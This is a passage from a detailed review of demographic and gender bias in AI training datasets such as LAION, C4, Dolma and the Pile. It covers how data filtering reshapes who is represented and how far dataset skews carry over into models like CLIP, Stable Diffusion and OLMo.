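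Some of the links are partly circular. If the classifier labels a woman Middle Eastern because she wears a headscarf, "Islam" will appear as a topic for Middle Eastern women. The model that wrote the descriptions may also have added stereotypes. It rarely used crime words, but used them about three times as often for men as for women.

The topic names are the least reliable part. The full list for Southeast Asians includes the programming language Java, which the researchers recognised as a confusion with the island. "Desserts" appears not far below "drought" for Middle Eastern men and probably means deserts. "Curling" ranks second for Black women and may refer to hair. An auditor should read some of the descriptions behind a topic before interpreting its name.

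### Faces in LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined the faces in the larger dataset. They drew about a million links from the "research" version of Re-LAION-5B, half with English captions and half with captions in other languages. They could download 464,161 images, in which they found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. They then used two common classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

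The FairFace and DeepFace classifiers both labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White, and both placed far more people in the 20 to 39 age range than an equal split across age groups would give. Images with captions in other languages were only slightly more racially diverse and had an even larger majority of men. The classifiers' results differed for smaller groups, with FairFace labelling more people Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did.

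The two classifiers' estimates of the male majority also differed. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. The gap is at least 9 percentage points, and the margin of sampling error is only about half a point, so a larger sample would not narrow the gap.

The classifiers' published accuracy cannot explain the gap either. FairFace classifies gender correctly for 94% of the faces in its benchmark, and DeepFace for 97.4% in another. At those error rates, FairFace's estimate could be off by at most 6 points and DeepFace's by at most 2.6, so the two could differ by at most 8.6 points. At least one of them must therefore make more mistakes on web pictures than on its benchmark. Men make up about 55% of Girrbach and colleagues' labelled boxes, which is closer to FairFace's figure, but that share comes from a different dataset and includes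 people whose faces are hidden.

The direction of the age pattern is more certain. Women are overrepresented among younger people and men among older ones. The crossover is at 30 using FairFace's age estimates and at 40 using DeepFace's, which tend to be higher. For women in their twenties, Ducher's Z is 0.35. However, the classifiers may share some errors, for example if make-up leads both to underestimate women's ages.

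A third program, Emo-AffectNet, classified facial expressions. Anger was linked to men (Z = 0.42) and happiness to women (Z = 0.19). The confidence interval for anger runs from 0.40 to 0.43, but it covers only sampling error. The program was trained on human labels, and it matches human labels for about two-thirds of the faces in its test set. If people see anger more readily in men's faces than in women's, the program will have learned to do the same, and part of the 0.42 will come from the labellers' bias.

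### Dead links and hidden faces

More than half of the links in the LAION-5B sample no longer worked, whereas Girrbach and colleagues had collected about 91% of LAION-400M in 2022. Links to some kinds of images stop working more often than others. A shop may delete product photographs when its stock changes, while a newspaper keeps its archive for decades, so the surviving images may overrepresent news and underrepresent fashion.

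FairFace classifies 57% of the faces in the surviving English images as male. If only 44% of the faces behind the dead links were male, the original English part would have had no male majority. A difference that large is unlikely, because LAION-400M has a male majority and few of its links were missing, but a smaller difference is plausible.

The safety cleaning could also have raised men's share of the faces, because explicit images probably show more women than men. In the extreme case where every removed image showed one woman's face, restoring those images would lower men's share of the English faces from 57% to about 53%.

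A sample of faces also leaves out people who are turned away, people in the background and fashion pictures cropped at the neck. It misses women who cover their faces, which may be one reason both classifiers found so few Middle Eastern women. A model can still learn from these pictures. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the curators of CommonPool found that models trained on pictures with blurred faces could still predict race and gender better than chance. Clothing and settings may have provided enough information, or the blurring may have missed many faces.

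### Datasets other than LAION

Girrbach and colleagues applied the same tools to CC12M, another collection of captioned web images, to see whether their findings were specific to LAION. They found 12.4 million people in 4.2 million images. The composition was similar to LAION's, with somewhat more people labelled White and more pictures of women and men together. This suggests that the imbalance comes largely from the web, although some of the similarity could come from the classifiers making the same mistakes on both datasets.

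Studies of image search provide more independent evidence because they don't depend on LAION's selection. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reviews several, including work by Gleason and colleagues, who found that general searches for people mostly return light-skinned and younger faces. Guilbeault and colleagues found stronger gender bias in images than in the accompanying text on Google, Wikipedia and IMDb. Search engines rank their results, so these studies don't measure the whole web either.

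CommonPool has 12.8 billion image-text pairs, making it larger than LAION-5B, and the two datasets overlap substantially. The audit of CommonPool focused on privacy. It estimated that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces and that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés.

Newer datasets also reuse LAION's images. About 45% of the 103.8 million images in MONET come from LAION, and another 13% come from image generators, so a model trained on MONET learns about people partly from the output of earlier models.

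## How filtering changes who is represented

The audits described so far mostly examined what was left after developers had thrown most of the web away. A filter changes a group's share whenever it removes that group's material at a different rate from everyone else's. If a group has a share p of the raw data, and the filter keeps a fraction k of its material and a fraction m of the rest, its new share is

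p × k ÷ [p × k + (1 − p) × m]

A group that makes up 2% of the raw data falls to 1.3% of the filtered data if the filter keeps 20% of the group's material and 30% of the rest. Each common type of filter can produce such a difference in how much it keeps.

| Filter | What it removes | Who may lose more |
|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | Text containing a listed word | Groups that use listed words in ordinary speech, or whose names often appear near them |
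| Quality classifier | Text unlike a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia | People who write about subjects that the reference seldom covers |
| Toxicity classifier | Text that a model scores as abusive | Groups whose name or dialect raises the score |
| Language identification | Pages that a program does not recognise as English | People who mix languages or mention foreign names |
| Image-caption similarity | Pairs that CLIP scores as a poor match | Groups whose pictures CLIP matches to words less well |

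### The C4 blocklist

C4 leaves out documents that contain any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs and words such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

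Researchers sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, including "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian". The researchers also read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the blocklist was meant to catch, though 50 documents give only a rough estimate.

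The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The dialect classifier makes many false matches on web text, so the removal rates for text by actual speakers of these dialects are uncertain. The blocklist is only part of the reason C4 has so little African American English, since without it the share of documents classified that way would still have been only about 0.11%, instead of 0.07%.

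Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for web data. A reclaimed slur means something different when a Black speaker uses it, and a hateful sentence may contain no word on the list.

### Quality classifiers and language detectors

To build a quality classifier, developers choose reference text they consider good and train a model to distinguish it from random web pages. They then discard the pages that look least like the reference. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference.

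*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a replica of GPT-3's filter on American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas scored higher. The filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Because all the newspaper texts were student journalism, genre is less likely to explain the difference in scores between areas than it would be on the open web.

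To study whose pages filters remove across the web, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the owner's location and occupation where the page gave them, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A filter that treated all occupations alike would have removed about 10% of the pages from each occupation, but the GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages. When the team kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.

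The classifier filtered largely by topic, because its reference data contains plenty of journalism and little about house repairs. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Organisations did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they can pay for editing. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

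Geography mattered most for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about products and equipment. But Asian pages still scored lowest on all the language detectors after the team controlled for topic. Some were in English but contained many names that the detectors misclassified as another language, while others had text in two languages. A country's GDP was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

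The study probably underestimates these differences for language, because it included only pages that one detector had already scored as more than 50% likely to be English. This left out the pages that such detectors are most likely to reject. The study did not measure race or gender, because people rarely state them on the kind of page it examined.

### CLIP filtering in DataComp

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined the standard filter for DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets. The filter takes image-caption pairs from a collection called CommonPool and keeps the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity scores between image and caption. The team looked for signs of social groups in the captions, images and web addresses, then compared how often pairs with each sign passed the filter.

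The filter excluded material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and kept more material relating to Western countries. Some of the groups it cut most were already scarce in the raw data, a pattern Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". A plausible cause is that CLIP has learned stereotypes. If it associates "engineer" with men, for example, it will give an accurately captioned photograph of a woman engineer a lower score than a similar photograph of a man.

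LAION used the same kind of filter, which may help explain two findings about its datasets. The faces in LAION-5B included relatively many young women and older men, while the groups that lost most in DataComp were young men and older women. DataComp's filter also kept pictures from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites at well above the average rate. If LAION's filter did the same, it would have increased the influence of news photography on associations between ethnic groups and crime. Nobody can check this directly because LAION did not publish the pairs it discarded.

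### Filters for harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of each group's mentions that a filter removed.

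| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
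| Quality, based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically reduce women's representation. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect on women's overall share is tiny. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list is applied. The quality filter based on Reddit links has a much larger effect, raising women's share to 24.7%. An auditor who looked only at the harm filters would therefore wrongly conclude that filtering reduced women's share in a corpus that used both.

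The effect is larger for some groups of women. "Pornographic actor" was the occupation most often removed for Western women, although it was not among their five most common occupations in the samples. The occupations removed for men were much the same as those in the original text. The test covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata. It also removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted the whole document, so the list probably had a larger effect in C4.

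Different harm filters remove different kinds of harmful text. C4's list matched mostly pornographic words, while the Hatebase list matched racist and misogynistic ones, along with innocent phrases such as "married to". The profanity-check tool flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters. Those that used Wikipedia as the reference for quality kept more than 90% of the sentences flagged as harmful, and those that used pages linked from Reddit kept 69%. In both cases, the filters kept a higher share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall.

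Outsiders can rarely run such tests on the filters behind current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers increasingly describe their filters in general terms or, as with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention filtering harmful text.

### Queer identity terms in LAION-400M

Díaz and colleagues describe a case in which every option has a serious drawback. In LAION-400M, the topics most associated with queer identity terms are largely sexual. A developer training an image generator for the public has good reason to remove sexual pictures, especially as many were published without the consent of the sex workers in them. But removing them could delete nearly half the instances of some identity terms.

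Suppose a term appears in 10,000 captions, 4,800 of them attached to sexual images.

| Option | What the model would learn from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 5,200 captions with non-sexual images | The term loses almost half its presence |
| Remove and rebalance | The same 5,200, given more weight or joined by 4,800 new images | Extra weight adds no variety, and new images cost money and need consent |
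| Tag | All 10,000, with sexual images labelled as such | The model can still produce sexual images, and the pictures taken without consent remain |
| Document | All 10,000, unchanged | The association remains, and everything depends on users heeding the warning |

Removal is among the easiest of these options, which helps explain its popularity. The table also assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. If it mistook a tenth of the non-sexual pictures for sexual ones, perhaps because they show two men kissing, only 4,680 would be left.

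The right choice depends on the model's purpose. For a public image generator, replacing the sexual images with other images of the group seems best if the developer can afford it, because this improves how the group is portrayed without making the group scarcer in the data. Tagging suits a content-moderation tool better, since the tool has to recognise sexual images. Documentation is worth doing in every case, but it doesn't change the data.

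### Reweighting at OpenAI

OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. To test the filter, it trained two versions of an earlier model with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtered model produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced images of almost only men.

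The filter cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The caption figures alone cannot explain the change in the pictures of CEOs, because if the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48% of their combined total. Either the filter removed far more of the relevant pictures of women, or the model amplified a small change.

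The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight:

1. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset.
2. It divided the probability of "unfiltered" by the probability of "filtered". An image with an 80% probability of being unfiltered got a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.
3. It multiplied the image's effect on training by that weight, as if the image appeared four times.

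OpenAI chose a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories of image instead of reproducing the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original levels. A model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias. This is good evidence that reweighting can undo a skew caused by filtering, but it was meant to restore the balance of the original dataset, which already led the model to draw more male CEOs than female ones.

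Weighting some images heavily also risks making the model copy them. OpenAI found that the model sometimes copied training images that had many near-duplicates, and a large weight has much the same effect as duplication.

More precise filters avoid some of these problems. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that for its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

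### Toxic text and the models trained on it

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a new language model less toxic, but it can also make the model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

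They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of these, steering, finds the parts of the network whose activity best distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shifts that activity away from the toxic pattern while the model writes. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and abusive statements about 13 minority groups.

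| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was worse without treatment but better with any of the treatments, though the gain from fine-tuning was small. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen little abuse may store the concept of toxicity mixed up with others, so suppressing it also damages unrelated abilities, while a model that has seen enough examples separates the concept more cleanly. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan.

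Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, and strong steering made the model trained on 10% 4chan data much worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment also used a small model and an extreme source. Its toxicity scores come from Perspective, which can rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it names a group. This flaw affects both columns, so it is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for steering.

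The effect of 4chan data on resistance to deliberate attacks is less clear. Under strong steering, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan data and 46% of the time against the model trained without it. With 200 prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Recognising abuse

A model used for moderation must be able to recognize abuse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan data rose. They also cite Longpre and colleagues (2023), who found that filtering out toxic text made a model worse at identifying toxicity and at most types of question answering. Filtering can therefore reduce the insults a model writes about frequently abused groups while making it worse at detecting insults that other people write about them.

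Tagging is meant to avoid this trade-off. Developers add a label such as "This is a toxic post" to each text before training, then ask for non-toxic text when they use the model. Li and colleagues tried this with their clean data and found that the toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 19.0. On a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic completions, the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. C4 contains little toxic text to label, which may have limited the effect of tagging.

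Researchers are also looking for methods that need neither deletion nor labels. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) introduces a way to train a model to understand toxic Reddit text without training it to write such text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) detoxifies the dataset itself, using a small model trained on hate speech. To test whether the method works for a group it was not designed around, its experiment excludes hate speech about disability from training and detoxification but includes it in the evaluation.

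### Text with negative regard

Low regard is a broader category than toxicity, because a text can portray a group negatively without being abusive. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* capped negative sentences about each group at 1%, which also cut the rate of the word "assaults" in sentences about Arabs to 26% of its original level. Favourable words appeared as often as before or slightly more often, with "generosity" and "hospitality" rising to as much as 112% of their original rates.

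The method is more selective than a blocklist. It keeps the sentence "Not every white person is racist and not every black person is a criminal", because the classifier rates its regard as neutral. But the cap changes how often each group appears. If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, cutting that share to 1% means deleting about 19% of all its sentences. A group with 5% negative sentences loses about 4%. The groups with the highest share of negative sentences therefore lose the largest share of their text, unless the developer replaces it.

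Because of the cost, Udagawa and colleagues did not test the altered text by training a model on it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a model might write fewer hostile sentences about these groups but also be worse at recognising hostile sentences. Toxicity and negative regard are different enough that this needs to be tested separately.

### Dialects, languages and cultures

Dodge and colleagues predict that removing text by and about minorities will make models work less well for those groups, for example in translation or search. This is plausible, since models generally do better on kinds of text that are more common in their training data, but the researchers did not train models with and without the blocklist. A test would have to compare two such models on text by real speakers of African American English and on other text, because the blocklist removes a fifth of all tokens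 and could weaken a model for everyone.

The evidence for image-text models is more direct. Developers often keep only pairs with English captions, and *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that a similarity filter can also favour English if the model that computes the similarity does. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found in *No Filter* that training only on English pairs disadvantages poorer communities and weakens a model's understanding of different cultures.

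Developers often justify training only on English image-text pairs by the results on popular benchmarks, which are mostly Western and in English. Pouget and colleagues found that models trained first on unfiltered pairs from around the world, and then on English ones, did better on tasks involving other cultures without doing worse on those benchmarks.

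## Whether dataset statistics predict model bias

The usual claim is that a concept's skew toward one group in the training data predicts the same skew in the model. For example, if most pictures captioned "librarian" show women, the model should also associate librarians with women. Researchers test for this bias transfer by measuring both skews for many concepts and correlating the results. As the first section explained, a strong correlation doesn't mean that the model reproduces the proportions in the data, or that the data caused the model's skew.

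### From LAION captions to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues ran this test on images, using the gender labels they had assigned to people in LAION-400M. They took their concepts from two lists. One, from a study of image search, has 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The other, So-B-IT, has 405 keywords on subjects such as appearance and healthcare. They dropped words that were missing from a standard lexical database or appeared in fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 categories and 356 keywords.

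1. For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.
2. To measure the word's gender association in CLIP, they compared its embedding with those of a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men. The score is the average similarity to the women minus the average similarity to the men, divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities.
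3. To measure it in Stable Diffusion, they entered prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 images that each showed one person of recognisable gender, or had generated 500. The score is the share of the usable images that show women.
4. They fitted a straight line from the data's numbers to each model's.

Across the 2,261 social categories, the share of women in a category's pictures explained 57% to 71% of the variance in CLIP's scores. It explained 64% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. This share is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of how both kinds of model treat a category.

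Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias, which is easy to misread because R-squared reflects only the differences between categories. It would be the same if Stable Diffusion drew 20 percentage points fewer women in every category.

The two Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so the test assumes that LAION-400M has similar gender patterns. Any difference between the datasets would probably weaken the fit, which makes 64% more impressive. But a shared labelling error could strengthen the fit. InternVL3-2B judged gender in the generated pictures, and it was also one of the three models whose answers were used to train the classifier for LAION-400M. If it tends to label anyone in a hard hat as male, for example, it will add some of the same skew to the labels for both the dataset and the generated pictures.

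### Probe images and word lists

R-squared for CLIP varied with the choice of probe images, the pictures of women and men used in the second step. It was 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two outside collections, one of which consists of faces.

CLIP's similarity score for the word "sailor" and a photograph of a woman depends on her clothes, her age and the background as well as her gender, so the measured association between the word and women varies with the photographs used. Photographs from LAION contain the same kinds of fashion shoots and sports grounds as CLIP's training data, so some of the better fit may come from the settings women and men tend to appear in. Cropped faces contain fewer of these cues. The lower figures may therefore be closer to the association with gender alone, while the higher one may better describe how CLIP handles ordinary web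 pictures. The same pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT keywords, probably because many are general words that often describe things other than people. For example, a caption may use "delicate" to describe lace, but the analysis still counts the woman wearing it as an example of a delicate person. The headline figures therefore apply to roles and occupations, and an auditor shouldn't assume they hold for adjectives.

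About a third of the variance remains unexplained. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R-squared by only one to three points, so nonlinearity accounts for little of it. Girrbach and colleagues expect second-order associations, in which a word picks up a skew from the words it tends to appear with, to explain more. Some of the remainder is also noise, since the share for a category with only 100 captions is a rough estimate.

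### Why the race results were inconclusive

Girrbach and colleagues tried to test race and ethnicity in the same way, but too few of the concepts appeared with people who were not White. Suppose a category has 100 usable pictures. If women make up 45% of the people in pictures overall, their share in the category will typically vary by about 5 points by chance, so a strong skew towards women or men will still be obvious. If a racial group makes up 2%, the expected number is two pictures, and chance could easily produce none or five, so a real doubling of the group's share would be hard to detect.

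Because of this noise, a line fitted to the measured shares would explain little of a model's bias even if the model copied the racial associations in its data perfectly. The result is therefore not evidence that racial bias transfers less than gender bias. Girrbach and colleagues suggest testing this on datasets deliberately rebalanced so that each group appears often enough to measure.

### Smaller and larger LAION datasets

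If training data shapes a model's bias, models trained on different datasets should differ in bias. The OpenCLIP project has released models trained on LAION-400M and on the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies of the larger dataset's effect. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) found stronger gender and racial skews in models trained on it. Birhane and colleagues (2024) found that larger datasets can strengthen harmful stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals.

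These comparisons can't separate the effects of dataset size and content. LAION used a looser similarity filter for the larger dataset, whose captions are hateful somewhat more often. The earlier comparison of 131 CLIP models by Ghate and colleagues suggests that content matters more, because the choice of dataset predicted the models' scores while the amount of data had no significant effect. A cleaner test would be to train one model on all of the larger dataset and another on a random fifth of it, so that only the size differed.

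### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

For text, Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with OLMo 7B, a language model trained on it. In a sample of Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations they examined appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. They then gave the model 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 completions of each under four settings that control how random the output is. They kept only completions whose gendered words all referred to the same gender.

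The share of women in the base model's completions correlated strongly with the share in Dolma. The wording of the prompt and the randomness setting together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the completions were about women.

Thaler and colleagues also tested two later versions of the model: OLMo 7B SFT, fine-tuned on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, trained further on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The table shows the skew score, which measures distance from an even split between women and men, and the average change in women's share compared with Dolma.

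| | Average skew score | Construction | Healthcare support | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.01 | |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 | +27.1 points |

Dolma and OLMo 7B Instruct have the same average score, but most occupations lean male in Dolma, while most lean female in the Instruct model's answers. Healthcare support workers, for example, went from an almost even split in Dolma to about 87% women in the model's answers. Because the score ignores direction, someone comparing only the averages might wrongly conclude that the model had reproduced its training data faithfully.

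The share of women also rose unevenly. In the Instruct model, it rose by about 52 percentage points for the life and social sciences but only 10 for construction and mining. The correlation with Dolma fell to moderate or low in the two later models, although typically male jobs still had relatively few women.

The fine-tuning data does not obviously predict these results. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered terms near occupations were male, a more balanced split than in Dolma. The preference data also leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. However, preference training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Because the preferred answers were less male, the training could have pushed the model towards women even though both sets leaned male. Thaler and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation,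 but nobody has retrained the model on altered preferences to check it. The prompts may also have contributed, because the base model continued a sentence while the later models answered a request to describe a person.

### OLMo 3 after post-training

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training stages. The researchers had each version write short life stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. A second model then inferred each person's gender from the story. In separate stories where the prompt did specify gender, the second model's answer matched it 90.5% of the time.

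After pretraining, OLMo 3 went through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark. The odds that a story was about a woman were higher after each stage than in the base model. The last column converts the odds into percentages for an occupation where the base model would write about women half the time.

| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, if 50% in the base model |
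|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

There is strong evidence that post-training as a whole raised the share of women, but weaker evidence that the second and third stages each added to the increase, because the three intervals overlap substantially.

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the first-stage data, about 2.1 million prompts and answers. They counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. A model that matched this ratio would write about women 52% of the time, well short of 70%. Most occupation mentions in the same data were about men, so a forecast based on them would have wrongly predicted a skew toward men.

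Post-training changed how often the model wrote about women overall much more than it changed the differences between occupations. Averaged over the four versions of the model, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. Dataset statistics might still predict how occupations rank in a finished assistant, but poorly predict how often it will write about women.

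### Two base models that lean opposite ways

The two OLMo studies seem to conflict even before post-training. Women appeared less often in text generated by the base version of OLMo 7B than in Dolma, whereas the base version of OLMo 3 represented workers as women more often than in US employment figures for nearly all of the 84 occupations Gadhia and colleagues studied. The different baselines don't fully explain this, since OLMo 3 represented most workers as women in some jobs that are mostly done by men.

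The prompts are a likely cause of the two studies' different results. Thaler and colleagues used openings that did not mention gender, so the model could default to "he". Gadhia and colleagues' prompt said that the writer would fill in missing details, such as "name, gender, ethnicity". Web text in which someone invents a character on request may well include more women than text that mentions a plumber in passing. The studies also counted gender differently, one with a list of gendered words and the other with a classifier that could take names into account.

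The training data could be another cause. OLMo 3 was trained on a newer dataset, and newer web text contains more chatbot-written text, which may already lean towards women. This is speculation, since Gadhia and colleagues did not count occupations in the pretraining data. Running both sets of prompts on both base models would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

### Diseases and demographic groups in the Pile

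In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested whether a corpus predicts which groups a model associates with a disease. They used the Pile, an open corpus, because the Pythia and Mamba model families were trained only on it. For each of 89 diseases, they counted how often terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders appeared within 250 tokens of a mention of the disease. They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America", using ten wordings for each pairing of disease and group, and ranked the groups by these probabilities.

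They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. It is the share of pairs of groups that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

For race, the models' rankings matched the corpus poorly. In the corpus, White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked either White or Black people first for most diseases. Indigenous people were second from last in the corpus for 86 diseases, but the models almost always ranked Hispanic people there. Pacific Islanders were last in both. The match was no better for diseases mentioned more often. Larger models followed the corpus's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones.

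Two problems weaken this evidence against bias transfer. The team did not separate racial uses of "white" from others, so "white blood cells" counts as a mention of White people, and a medical corpus contains many such phrases. They also ranked groups by raw counts instead of measuring association. White people would rank first for nearly every disease because the corpus mentions them most, so the ranking contains almost no information about which diseases are linked to which group. A test that used PMI and filtered ambiguous words could give a different result.

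Agreement was stronger for gender, but it is easy to overstate with only three groups. Nonbinary people ranked last in the corpus, so a model that also ranks them last matches the corpus on two of the three pairs. Its tau is then at least 0.33, even if it always reverses the order of women and men.

Neither set of rankings closely matched actual rates of disease. For the 15 diseases with usable American health statistics, the models' rankings had almost no correlation with each group's real rates. Chen and colleagues also tested widely used models such as Llama 2, and found that none of the methods for turning them into assistants brought them closer to the real rates. In English, every method they tested on the largest Llama 2 model increased its preference for women over men, much as in the OLMo studies. The Mistral and Llama models favoured women when asked in Chinese but men when asked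 in French.

### Political stances

Some political opinions in a corpus, such as those on migration or gay rights, concern social groups. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in training data with those of OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used a language model to label whether sampled documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including restricting migration and expanding the welfare state. To find the models' stances, they asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement to average out the effect of wording.

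The average correlation between a dataset and a model was 0.87. This is high, but each correlation was calculated from only eight policies, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.87 runs from about 0.43 to 0.98. The labels were also imprecise, particularly for law and order.

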